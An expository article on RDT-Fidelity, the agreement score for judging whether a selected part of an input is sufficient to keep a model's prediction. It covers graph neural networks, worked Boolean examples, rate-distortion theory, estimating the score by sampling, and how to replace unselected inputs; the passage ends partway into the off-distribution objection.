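# Fidelity of explanations as expected prediction agreement when the other inputs are resampled

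## What it means to test whether an explanation is sufficient

In explainable machine learning, the agreement score is used to evaluate explanations that attribute a model's prediction to a small part of the input, such as a patch of pixels or a few words. To compute it, an evaluator keeps that part fixed, replaces everything else with random values, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The score is the share of runs in which the model predicts the same class as it did for the original input. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) introduced this measure as RDT-Fidelity for graph neural networks, which are models that take linked objects as input.

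### Explanations that select inputs

These explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are produced after training and leave the model unchanged. A neural network that rejects a loan application outputs a class and perhaps a probability, but the applicant can't learn from either which entries on the form mattered. In the United States, creditors must state the principal reasons for such a rejection, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines an algorithm that one US bank has proposed for choosing them. Developers want similar information when a model makes a mistake, because the mistake may come from a feature that just happened to correlate with the right answer in the training data.

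An explanation of this kind is a mask over the inputs. A hard mask marks each input as in or out. The selected inputs form the set S, and the rest form its complement. A soft mask gives each input a weight between 0 and 1, which ranks the inputs but doesn't separate those that matter from those that don't. Funke and colleagues argue that hard masks are preferable because people find soft ones difficult to interpret. Hard masks also suit the resampling test better because they specify which inputs to hold fixed. With a soft mask, an evaluator commonly keeps the k inputs with the highest weights, and the choice of k affects the result.

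### Graph neural networks

Much of the work on the agreement score concerns graph neural networks (GNNs). A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In Cora, a standard test dataset, each node is a scientific paper and each edge is a citation. Each node has a list of features that record which words occur in the paper, and the model's task is to predict the paper's subject area. A GNN uses these lists as the nodes' initial representations. Each layer then updates every node's representation by combining it with those of its neighbours (by a sum, an average or a learned weighting) and applying a learned transformation. A node's final representation determines its predicted class.

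After one layer, a node's representation depends on its direct neighbours, after two layers on their neighbours as well, and after L layers on everything within L steps. Funke and colleagues call this region the node's computational graph. *GNNExplainer* (2019), an early and widely used explanation method, starts from the observation that this region fully determines the information available for the prediction. An explainer can therefore ignore the rest of the graph and select nodes, features or both from within the region. Some newer designs have no such boundary. The survey *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) includes graph transformers, in which global attention can connect distant nodes within a single layer.

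### The missing answer key

An explanation of a trained network is hard to check because nobody has the correct one to compare it with. Funke and colleagues liken collecting the correct explanation to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about".

Human judges can't determine whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations wouldn't need them. People can judge plausibility, which is how convincing they find an explanation, but plausibility and faithfulness differ whenever a model works in a way that no person would. If a classifier recognises negative film reviews by some quirk of punctuation, a faithful explanation has to name the punctuation, and most readers will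 find that unconvincing.

Researchers have also tried to plant the correct explanation in the data. In one common design, they attach small five-node "houses" (a square with a triangle on top) to a random graph, label the house nodes by their position, and train a GNN to predict the labels. An explanation of a house node then counts as correct if it returns the house. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for GNN explanations, object that nothing guarantees that the GNN relied on the planted structure. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) provides some evidence for this objection. It reports that the house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so do the square and the triangle, which are smaller. An explainer that returned only the triangle would score lower for leaving out nodes that the prediction may not have needed.

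Anyone with access to a model can check an explanation against the model's behaviour by running it on altered inputs. They can test for sufficiency, meaning that the selected inputs are enough to keep the prediction, and for necessity, meaning that changing the selected inputs changes the prediction. Faithfulness cannot be checked directly because the model's decision process cannot be observed, so evaluators use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The agreement score is one such proxy because it measures sufficiency.

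### Fix, resample, predict, count

Suppose a GNN assigns a paper in Cora to the subject "neural networks", and an explainer selects three nodes and ten words as the reason. The evaluator keeps the values of those ten word features on those three nodes and randomly replaces every other feature value in the computational graph. Funke and colleagues draw each replacement from the values that the same feature takes across the dataset. The evaluator then runs the GNN on this partly random input and checks whether it still predicts "neural networks". The evaluator repeats this process for 100 samples, as Funke and colleagues did. If the prediction stays the same for 87 of them, the estimated agreement score is 0.87.

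*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the reasoning behind the procedure. If the fixed part of the input contains the information that was relevant to the decision, then random values elsewhere will mostly leave the class prediction unchanged. Repeated sampling matters because a prediction that stays the same under one filling may change under many others. Filling the rest of the input only once, usually with zeros, takes less compute but can miss these changes.

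*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a sufficient reason as a set of inputs that preserves the prediction whatever values the other inputs take. Critics of this strict definition say that a few unusual combinations of the other inputs can make an explanation too large to be informative. Many researchers therefore require only that the prediction stay the same with probability at least δ, a chosen threshold such as 0.95. A set that meets this threshold is called δ-sufficient.

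### An example with three bits

For a small enough model, exact counting can replace sampling. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study the score for Boolean functions, which take bits as input and return a bit, with every unselected bit replaced by a fair coin flip. Take the function

f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3).

The function f returns 1 if x1 is 1 or if x2 and x3 are both 1. The input to explain is (1,1,1), for which f returns 1.

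The empty set is an explanation that selects nothing, so all three bits are resampled and the eight possible inputs are equally likely. The function f returns 1 on all four inputs with x1 = 1, but only on (0,1,1) among the four with x1 = 0. The output therefore agrees with the original in five of the eight cases, and the empty set scores 5/8.

Now select x2 alone and hold it at 1. The function reduces to x1 OR x3, which fails only when both coins land on 0, so {x2} scores 3/4. Selecting x1 alone settles the matter, because f returns 1 whatever happens to the other two bits, and {x1} scores 1. So does {x2,x3}, by the other route through the formula, which means that one prediction can have several sufficient sets. The full list is short:

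| Selected set | Bits left to chance | Cases with output 1 | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x1, x2, x3 | 5 of 8 | 5/8 |
| {x2} | x1, x3 | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| {x3} | x1, x2 | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| {x1} | x2, x3 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| {x2, x3} | x1 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| {x1, x2} | x3 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| {x1, x3} | x2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| {x1, x2, x3} | none | 1 of 1 | 1 |

### Why the size of the set has to be limited

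Five of the eight sets in the table score 1, including the full input. The full input scores 1 for any deterministic model, because there is nothing left to resample and the model always gives the same output for the same input. An explainer that always returned the whole input would therefore get a perfect score without explaining anything. The set {x1, x2} has a milder form of the same defect, since x2 adds nothing once x1 is fixed.

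The score therefore needs a second criterion that penalises large explanations. One can fix a threshold δ and look for the smallest set that reaches it, or fix a size and look for the highest-scoring set. For this reason, Rathee and colleagues report a measure of size alongside the agreement score in their benchmark.

Bassan and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "smallest". A sufficient set is subset-minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient, and cardinally minimal if no sufficient set has fewer members. With δ = 1, the set {x2, x3} is subset-minimal, because dropping either bit lowers the score to 3/4. It is not cardinally minimal, because {x1} is sufficient with only one bit. A search that starts from the full input and drops bits one at a time could stop at either set, depending on which bit it tries first.

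Whether the full input is guaranteed to score 1 depends on what counts as "the rest" of the input. With three bits, or an image of fixed resolution, the rest is a definite list of values. Graphs and texts vary in size, and a stricter notion of sufficiency requires the prediction to hold for every larger graph or text that contains the selected part. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the whole input can fail this stricter requirement. For example, the complete review "great" is positive, but it also occurs inside "not great", which is negative. The paper also reports that 25 of 183 molecules in MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, are contained in a molecule with the opposite label. The resampling test avoids this problem as long as it changes only the values of existing inputs and adds no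 new ones.

### Why selecting nothing does not score zero

The baseline is the score of the empty set, which is the probability that the model predicts the original class when every input is random, so it depends on both the model and the prediction being explained. In the example, the empty set scores 5/8 because f returns 1 on five-eighths of random inputs. For the input (0,0,0), f returns 0, so the empty set scores only 3/8. If a model gives the same answer to every input, the empty set scores 1, which is reasonable because no input is needed to keep the prediction the same.

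Funke and colleagues measured this floor by using an empty explanation as a baseline for four GNN architectures on three citation datasets. Its average agreement score ranged from 0.15 to 0.42. Much of the variation follows the number of classes. The empty explanation scored between 0.15 and 0.18 on Cora, which has seven subject areas, and between 0.36 and 0.42 on PubMed, which has three.

A raw score is hard to interpret without this floor. In the three-bit example, the set {x2} scores 0.75, only 0.125 above the floor, while an explanation with the same score on Cora would be almost 0.6 above it. The floor also constrains the choice of threshold, because the empty set is δ-sufficient if δ is below the floor. For the input (1,1,1), the empty set scores 0.625, so it is the smallest δ-sufficient set when δ = 0.6.

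## The score, its origin in rate-distortion theory, and its estimation

### Distortion

RDT-Fidelity grew out of a measure that compares output scores instead of classes. Macdonald and colleagues consider a classifier Φ that takes an input x with d components and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely x is to belong to some class. They form a random input y that equals x on the selected set S and takes random values on the complement. The distortion of S is

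D(S) = E[½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²],

where E is the average over all random fillings. The distortion is 0 if the score never moves, as happens when S is the full input. Macdonald and colleagues then look for the smallest set whose distortion stays within a limit ε, and they call its size the rate-distortion function:

R(ε) = min{|S| : D(S) ≤ ε}.

In the three-bit example, f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) and the input is (1,1,1). With no inputs fixed, the output changes in three of the eight cases. Each change contributes ½, so the empty set has a distortion of 3/16. Fixing x2 or x3 alone lowers the distortion to 1/8, and fixing x1 alone lowers it to 0. R(ε) is therefore 0 if ε is at least 3/16, and 1 if ε is smaller.

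For a classifier that returns only 0 or 1, distortion and agreement carry the same information. The difference Φ(x) − Φ(y) is 0 when the two outputs agree and 1 or −1 when they don't. Its square is 0 or 1, and the average of the square is the probability of disagreement. If p is the agreement score, then

D(S) = ½(1 − p).

Therefore, p is at least δ exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. For example, a threshold of δ = 0.95 corresponds to a distortion limit of 0.025. Finding the smallest δ-sufficient set is then the same task as computing the rate-distortion function.

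Macdonald and colleagues also split the distortion into two parts, a squared bias and a variance:

D(S) = ½(Φ(x) − E[Φ(y)])² + ½Var[Φ(y)].

The bias is the gap between the original score and the average score under random filling, and the variance is the spread of the scores around that average. For a 0/1 classifier, the two parts are ½(1 − p)² and ½p(1 − p), which add up to the total of ½(1 − p).

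### The mask formula and RDT-Fidelity

Funke and colleagues carry this construction over to graphs. Their input is a matrix X with one row for each node in the computational graph and one column for each feature. An explanation S consists of a set of nodes and a set of features. The mask matrix M has a 1 wherever a selected row meets a selected column, and a 0 everywhere else. The perturbed input is

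Y_S = X ⊙ M + Z ⊙ (1 − M),

where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, the 1 stands for a matrix of ones, and Z holds the random replacement values. Suppose there are two nodes with three word features each, and the explanation selects features 1 and 3 on node 1:

| Matrix | Node 1 | Node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X (original) | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 |
| M (mask) | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 |
| Z (random) | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
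| Y_S (perturbed) | 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

A mask of this form always selects a rectangular block, so an explanation can't fix one word on one node and a different word on another without fixing both words on both nodes. The earlier Cora example, with three nodes and ten words, fixes 30 entries. Cora has 1,433 word features, and the median computational graph in the experiments had 19 nodes, so in a graph of that size the other 27,197 entries would be random.

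RDT-Fidelity is the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when the predicted class stays the same and 0 when it changes:

F(S) = E[1{Φ(X) = Φ(Y_S)}].

Here Φ returns a class, and the expected value of the indicator is the probability of agreement. The formula works for any number of classes. The quantity was in use before it was called fidelity. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) uses the term same-decision probability, which dates from 2012, for a version that differs mainly in the distribution of the replacement values.

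### Validity and expected validity

Funke and colleagues describe RDT-Fidelity as expected validity. An explanation has validity 1 if the prediction stays the same when every unselected feature is set to one fixed value, usually 0. Otherwise, its validity is 0. RDT-Fidelity instead resamples the unselected features many times and averages the results.

A toy model in their paper shows why one filling isn't enough. Four nodes each carry a number between −2 and 3, and the model predicts class 1 if the numbers add up to at least 0. If every number is replaced by 0, the model still predicts class 1, so the empty explanation has a validity of 1. Changing a single 0 to −1 changes the prediction. If the replacement values are instead whole numbers from −2 to 3, all equally likely, the sum is at least 0 in 986 of 1,296 cases, so the empty explanation has an agreement score of only 0.76.

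On real data, either measure can be higher than the other. For a graph attention network on Cora, GNNExplainer's explanations had an average validity of 0.95 and an average RDT-Fidelity of 0.66. For another architecture on CiteSeer, also a citation dataset, explanations that the Zorro algorithm built to have high RDT-Fidelity averaged 0.87 on that measure and 0.77 on validity. Random replacement may almost never set all the other inputs to zero, so a high average over random fillings is little evidence about the prediction in that case.

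### What counting classes leaves out

Funke and colleagues and Rathee and colleagues justify the measure by saying that the expected classifier score should stay nearly the same when the rest of the input is random, but their formula measures only whether the predicted class stays the same. These two criteria can give different results for neural networks, which return graded scores. The cases below assume a two-class model that predicts the class when its score is at least 0.5, and a selected set of inputs for which every random filling of the other inputs gives the same score.

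| Score on the original input | Score on every random filling | Agreement score | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.115 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.031 |

In the first case, the selected inputs keep the class but lose almost all of the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues object to same-decision probability for this reason, noting that doctors care more about the odds that a patient has cancer than about a yes or no. They prefer the expected prediction, the average output score over the random fillings. Their measure differs from distortion in the third case, where the selected inputs raise the score from 0.70 to 0.95. This change counts as an error under distortion but as an improvement under expected prediction.

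The expected prediction still gives a lower bound on the agreement score. Let T be the decision threshold and U the highest score that the model can return once S is fixed. Fillings that keep the class contribute at most U to the average, and fillings that change it contribute less than T. The average is therefore at most pU + (1 − p)T, and rearranging gives the bound that Wang and colleagues prove:

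p ≥ (expected prediction − T)/(U − T).

With T = 0.5, U = 1 and an expected prediction of 0.9, the agreement score is at least 0.8.

Low distortion also implies high agreement if the original score is far enough from the threshold. When the score is a distance m above T, a filling can change the class only by moving the score by more than m. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most 2D(S)/m². With a score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, m is 0.4, so a distortion of 0.008 limits disagreement to 10%. With a score of 0.51, as in the second case, m is only 0.01, and the same distortion gives a bound above 1, which does not limit disagreement.

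Comparing scores also has a drawback, because someone has to choose the scale. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) replace the squared difference with a general distance d between two model outputs. They list the squared difference in the raw class scores and the squared difference in the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Adding 5 to every raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but produces a squared difference of 25 on the raw scale. The choice may matter less in practice, since *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, by Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), compares several distances between probabilities and finds no significant effect on the explanations.

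The agreement score also fits this general form. If d is 0 for equal classes and 1 for different ones, the expected distortion is 1 − p. The score doesn't depend on whether the model's outputs are raw scores or probabilities, since the same class ranks highest on both scales.

For models that predict a number instead of a class, *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) uses the probability that the output stays within a chosen tolerance of the original. The same idea would help with class probabilities. With a tolerance of 0.1, the first case in the table would score 0 instead of 1.

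### The stability theorem

Funke and colleagues also want explanations to be stable, meaning that their validity should vary little from one filling to another. They define stability as

γ(S) = 1/(1 + Var(V)),

where V is the validity under a random filling. Their theorem states that an explanation with RDT-Fidelity p has a stability of 1/(1 + p(1 − p)). The proof is short. V is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the mean of V² is also p. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which is p − p² = p(1 − p), and substituting this into the definition gives the result.

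The theorem is correct, but it adds nothing to p. The product p(1 − p) lies between 0 and ¼, so stability can only take values between 0.8 and 1. It is also symmetric around p = 0.5:

| Agreement score p | Stability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.887 |
| 0.50 | 0.800 |
| 0.85 | 0.887 |
| 0.98 | 0.981 |
| 1 | 1 |

An explanation that almost always fails is as stable as one that almost always works, because stability depends only on the variance term of the distortion and not on the bias term. The empty explanation, whose lowest average score on Cora is 0.15, is therefore as stable as an explanation scoring 0.85. Both have a variance term of ½p(1 − p) = 0.064, but the bias term is 0.361 at p = 0.15 and only 0.011 at p = 0.85.

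Funke and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation with zero validity everywhere has perfect stability, and they say that stability needs a second metric alongside it. They restrict their conclusion to scores above 0.5, where stability rises with p, and don't report stability separately. Within that range, stability is only p on another scale. Rathee and colleagues repeat that explanations with high RDT-Fidelity are highly stable, but this restates the definition, so it shouldn't count as a further point in an explanation's favour.

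Other authors use "stable" differently. In some earlier work on graphs, an explanation is stable if the explainer returns nearly the same one after a small change to the input. The theorem doesn't apply to this kind of stability, because the resampling test never reruns the explainer. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) starts from an input that contains only the selected features, adds up to r of the missing original features at random, and measures how often the prediction stays the same. This stability rate is a probability of agreement, so unlike γ it distinguishes 0.15 from 0.85. But it is measured by restoring original features rather than replacing them with random ones.

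### How many samples the estimate needs

Exact counting is feasible for three bits but not for 27,000 matrix entries, so evaluators estimate p from N independent random fillings. Each filling either preserves the prediction, with probability p, or changes it, so the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.85 and the 100 samples that Funke and colleagues use, it is about 0.036. A 95% interval extends roughly 0.07 to either side, so explanations that score 0.85 and 0.90 may well be equally good.

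Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the unknown p. The probability that the estimate misses p by more than h is at most 2exp(−2Nh²). To keep this probability at or below α, it is enough to take

N ≥ ln(2/α)/(2h²).

Jin and colleagues use this bound for their stability rate, and it applies unchanged to the agreement score. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires N = ln(40)/0.005, which rounds up to 738 samples. N grows with the inverse square of the error, so an error of at most 0.01 takes 18,445 samples. With 100 samples, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.136 at the same confidence.

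These numbers are conservative because the inequality holds for every value of p. If p is near 0.85, the usual normal approximation gives ±0.05 with about 200 samples. Neither calculation depends on the number of inputs or the size of the network, so a larger model makes each run slower but doesn't require more runs.

Often every sampled prediction agrees, and then a tighter bound is available. If the true score were below 1 − h, the chance of N agreements in a row would be less than (1 − h)^N. Jin and colleagues set this equal to α, which gives

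N ≥ ln(α)/ln(1 − h).

At 95% confidence, 59 agreements out of 59 support a score of at least 0.95, 100 out of 100 support at least 0.97, and 299 out of 299 support at least 0.99. The corresponding result from Jin and colleagues bounds how common small additions of features that change the prediction are, although they present it as a way to certify that no such addition exists. Some filling of the other inputs may still change the class, however many samples agree.

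High thresholds need care for the same reason. An explanation with a true score of 0.95 has a 12% chance of agreeing in at least 98 of 100 runs, which would make it appear to meet a threshold of 0.98. All these figures assume that the evaluator chose the set before drawing the samples. A search that picks sets by their estimated scores tends to select sets whose estimates are too high by chance.

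Averages over many predictions are much more precise. Funke and colleagues average over 300 nodes with 100 samples each, and these 30,000 runs bring the standard error from resampling below 0.003. The choice of nodes then matters more, because if scores vary widely between nodes, another random selection of 300 could shift the average by 0.02 or 0.03.

Distortion can also be estimated by sampling, but Macdonald and colleagues warn that this may be infeasible for some inputs and distributions. Since D(S) depends only on the mean and variance of Φ(y), they approximate those two numbers by passing a mean and a variance through the network layer by layer, treating the values at each layer as normally distributed. For a graded output, the mean and variance don't determine the agreement score, which depends on how often the output falls on the original side of the threshold.

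### How far the comparison with data compression holds

Rate-distortion theory is Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression. A sender describes a random source, such as a stream of bits, and a receiver reconstructs it with some errors. The rate is the number of bits that the sender uses per symbol, and the distortion is the average reconstruction error. Shannon proved that the lowest possible rate for a distortion of at most D is

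R(D) = min I(X; X̂),

where X is the source, X̂ is the reconstruction, and the minimum runs over all random ways of producing X̂ from X that keep the average error within D. The mutual information I(X; X̂) measures how many bits the reconstruction reveals about the source.

In explanation, the selected inputs correspond to the compressed message, and the change in the model's output corresponds to the reconstruction error. As in compression, a larger selection allows a smaller error, and one can limit either the error, as Macdonald and colleagues do, or the size of the selection, as Kolek and colleagues do.

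Macdonald and colleagues trace the trade-off between distortion and the number of pixels kept for image classifiers. They start from a random image, restore the original pixels in the order an explainer ranks them, and record the average distortion as they go. They use 512 random fillings per image for handwritten digits and 64 for colour photographs. A ranking gives only one set of pixels of each size, so apart from sampling error the resulting curve can't fall below the lowest distortion possible at each size.

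The comparison with rate-distortion theory is weaker for the rate. Funke and colleagues start from Shannon's formula and argue that minimising the mutual information between explanation and input amounts to minimising the size of the explanation. But the two quantities differ, and an example from Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, shows how large the gap can be. A sender has two fair bits, transmits the first and discards the second. The rate is 0.5 bits per symbol, and on average a quarter of the reconstructed bits are wrong. Shannon's limit for that error is 0.189 bits per symbol. No two-bit code does better than this one, but codes for very long sequences can approach the limit because they can encode many bits jointly. Like the two-bit code, an explanation has to keep some inputs and drop the rest.

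Set size also doesn't reflect how informative each input is. A word that occurs in half of all documents carries one bit, and a word that occurs in 1% of them carries 0.08 bits on average, but each adds one to the size of S. The size also leaves out the bits needed to specify which inputs the explainer selected. Naming ten of Cora's 1,433 words takes about 83 bits, while their ten values (present or absent) take at most ten. Funke and colleagues report size as the entropy of the normalised mask, which for a hard mask with k selected elements is the logarithm of k, whatever values those elements have.

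Shannon's theory also concerns a random source, while an explanation concerns one fixed input. The mutual information between a constant and anything else is zero, so the formula has no useful meaning for a single x. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) describes how Vereshchagin and Vitányi extended the theory to individual objects in 2004 using algorithmic information. Their version replaces mutual information with the length of the shortest program that produces an object, which is still different from the number of selected inputs.

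Kolek and colleagues point out in their work on images that compression minimises the error in the picture, while their method minimises the error in the model's output under the same limit on the number of coefficients. A filling can therefore look nothing like the original image and still have zero distortion, provided the model's output is unchanged.

Macdonald and colleagues say only that they borrowed the terminology from information theory, which is accurate. Funke and colleagues go further and present rate-distortion theory as the theoretical grounding of RDT-Fidelity. Shannon's limit comes from a theorem about what any code can achieve, but R(ε) has no comparable theorem. It is defined as the size of the smallest set that meets the distortion limit ε. The agreement score is meaningful without such a theorem because it is defined as a probability.

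## What to put in place of the unselected inputs

An agreement score depends on the distribution used to replace the unselected inputs. Two evaluators can test the same selected set on the same model and get scores of 1 and ½ only because they replaced the other inputs differently. The options range from a single fixed value to a separate model that generates the replacements, and the score measures something different with each.

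### Zeros, means and other fixed values

Setting each unselected input to a fixed value, such as zero or that input's average over the dataset, takes the least computation. The score is then the 0-or-1 validity described earlier. But the model may use that value as information. For example, a zero in the income field of a loan application describes an applicant with no income. Funke and colleagues point out that some datasets don't allow zeros, and that zeros can have side effects in a model that pools its inputs by taking their minimum.

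They also prefer observed feature values for a more basic reason. They consider an input irrelevant if its value does not matter, which is different from the input being missing. If a word is irrelevant to a prediction, the prediction should hold with or without the word, and setting its input to zero tests only whether the prediction holds without it.

Images have the same problem. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave an image classifier pictures made entirely of replacement values. If these values carried no information, the classifier should have scored every class about equally, but for most types of replacement it confidently predicted particular classes. If the classifier labels a plain grey image "jellyfish", then replacing unselected pixels with grey gives the empty set a validity of 1 for every image that the classifier labels "jellyfish".

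A fixed replacement makes more sense when someone has a specific comparison in mind. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official guidance on US credit denials gives two example benchmarks for finding the principal reasons: the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the average among all applicants. The bank procedure they examine uses a third, the profile of an approved applicant. These values are deliberately informative, since a rejected applicant may want to know what separates them from someone who got the loan. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of comparison needs to be justified by how the explanation will be used.

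### Drawing each input separately

In the earlier Cora example, each unselected input is drawn independently from its feature's observed values. The score then measures how often the prediction stays the same when these inputs take values that are individually plausible but unrelated to the other inputs.

How plausible the values are depends on the distribution they are drawn from. In one place, Funke and colleagues describe a random choice from the set of possible values, which for a word feature would be a fair coin flip. Their pseudocode instead draws from the feature's column in the data, which their appendix calls the global distribution of features. If a word occurs in 1% of papers, a coin flip inserts it half the time and a draw from its column inserts it 1% of the time. With Cora's 1,433 words, coin flips would produce papers with about 717 distinct words each, whereas draws from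 the columns preserve the average number of words.

Independent draws give each word the right frequency but break every correlation in the data, including those between two unselected inputs. A resampled paper therefore mixes vocabulary from all the subject areas.

### Taking whole rows from the dataset

An evaluator can keep the correlations among the unselected inputs by taking all their values from a single randomly chosen item in the dataset. The selected inputs keep their original values, and the score is the share of these combined items for which the prediction stays the same.

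Filling the unselected inputs from whole rows of the dataset can give a very different score from drawing each input independently. Suppose a model predicts class 1 exactly when x2 = x3, and in the data these two are fair bits that always match. If neither is selected, independent draws match half the time, so the score is ½, while bits taken from the same row always match, so the score is 1. When no inputs are selected, whole-row sampling always produces a real input, and the score is the share of the dataset that the model assigns to the class being explained.

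Filling in the unselected inputs from a whole row of data can still produce values that clash with the selected ones. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give an example with 20 features. In 99% of the items, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In the other 1%, the first five features are close to one of these values and the rest are close to the other, and a model learns to flag these items as outliers. Suppose the first five features are selected from a normal item whose features are all near 1. Half of the randomly chosen rows have values near 0 in the other 15 places, and combining these with the selected values produces the pattern of an outlier. The agreement score for the prediction "normal" is therefore about ½, even though 99% of real items whose first five features are near 1 are normal.

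### Conditional draws and the copied feature

The 99% in this example is the score under conditional draws, in which the unselected values come only from inputs that share the selected values. Bassan and colleagues define δ-sufficient sets in this way, with the condition

Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ,

where z is a random input from the data distribution and z_S and x_S are the values of z and x on the selected set. The score is the share of realistic inputs with these selected values that the model puts in the same class. If all the inputs are statistically independent, conditional draws, whole rows and independent draws are equivalent. Correlated inputs can make them differ a great deal.

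Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example to show how. The model reads only x1, which is a fair bit, and returns it as the prediction. A second input, x2, is always a copy of x1, but the model ignores it. For the input (1,1), the agreement scores are:

| Selected set | Zeros | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|---|
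| none | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| {x1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {x2} | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| {x1, x2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The methods disagree in the third row. With x2 fixed at 1, a conditional draw always sets x1 to 1, because no real input has x2 = 1 and x1 = 0. The prediction never changes, so x2 gets a perfect score even though the model ignores it. A search for the smallest sufficient set could return either {x1} or {x2}. Independent draws give {x2} a score of ½, the same as the empty set, but half of the test inputs are (0,1), which never occurs in real data. Filling with zeros looks like a good compromise here only because the input is (1,1). For (0,0), it gives every set a score of 1, including the empty one.

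The result for {x2} under independent draws follows from a general rule. If the model ignores all the selected inputs, fixing them has no effect on its output, so the set scores the same as the empty set. This rule holds for fixed values, independent draws and whole rows. It fails for conditional draws, because fixing one input also changes the distribution of the inputs the model uses.

Conditional draws are also hard to carry out. An evaluator can look for items in the dataset with the same selected values, but a combination of ten words on three nodes may match only the original, which makes the score 1 whatever the model does. Exact matching works for small problems, and Frye and colleagues used it on survey data with ten yes-or-no features. Larger problems require a model of how the inputs depend on one another, and errors in that model affect the score.

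### True to the model or true to the data

Most of the debate over these options comes from work on Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all possible orders of revealing the inputs. Computing it requires the model's expected output when only some inputs are known, so one must again choose what to put in place of the others.

Janzing and colleagues argue against conditioning. They distinguish an object's features in the world from the numbers entered into a program. The program's output depends only on those numbers, whatever correlations hold in the world, so they treat the numbers as causes of the output. Fixing some of the numbers is then an intervention that doesn't affect the others, so the unselected inputs should keep their ordinary joint distribution. Drawing whole rows preserves that distribution. In the copied-feature example, x2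 gets the same Shapley value as x1 under conditional draws and zero under unconditional draws.

Frye and colleagues reply that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is a poor guide to how it works. If two models agree on every realistic input and differ only on unrealistic ones, unconditional draws will produce different explanations for the same decisions. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for depending on sex. The copy made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. With unconditional draws, the importance of sex fell to zero in the copy, while conditional draws gave similar explanations for both networks. A company could use this kind of training to hide discrimination from an auditor.

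I think both results in this experiment are correct, because they concern different facts. The second network no longer relies on the entry for sex, but it still makes nearly the same decisions using other entries that correlate with sex. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects the second fact to redlining, where an apparently neutral variable is a proxy for a protected one. It also argues that both approaches are seriously flawed, because conditional draws require another model of how the features relate and unconditional draws create inputs outside the data distribution.

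In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude that the choice depends on the application. Their first case is a bank's loan model, where a rejected applicant wants to know what to change. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value and set up to ten of the top features to their averages. Using the unconditional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more. This result was nearly guaranteed because their model is linear in the log odds, so setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly the feature's unconditional Shapley value. The example still shows why an explanation doesn't help an applicant if it names an input the model never uses.

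In their second case, from biology, they used real gene expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated the response to a drug as the sum of 40 out of 1,000 genes plus noise, and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Such a model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, which may include the gene that matters. The conditional ranking spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist choosing genes for further testing uses the model only to learn about the disease.

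Faithfulness concerns how the model reached its output, so Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument for that purpose. A conditional score of 1 doesn't show that the model used the selected inputs. Unconditional draws avoid this problem, but they require running the model on inputs that may never occur, and its behaviour on those may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones.

### The off-distribution objection and retraining

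In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) relate this concern to a basic assumption of machine learning, that test data resemble training data. Removing pixels breaks this assumption. If the prediction then changes, it could be because information was lost or because the new image is unlike the training images.

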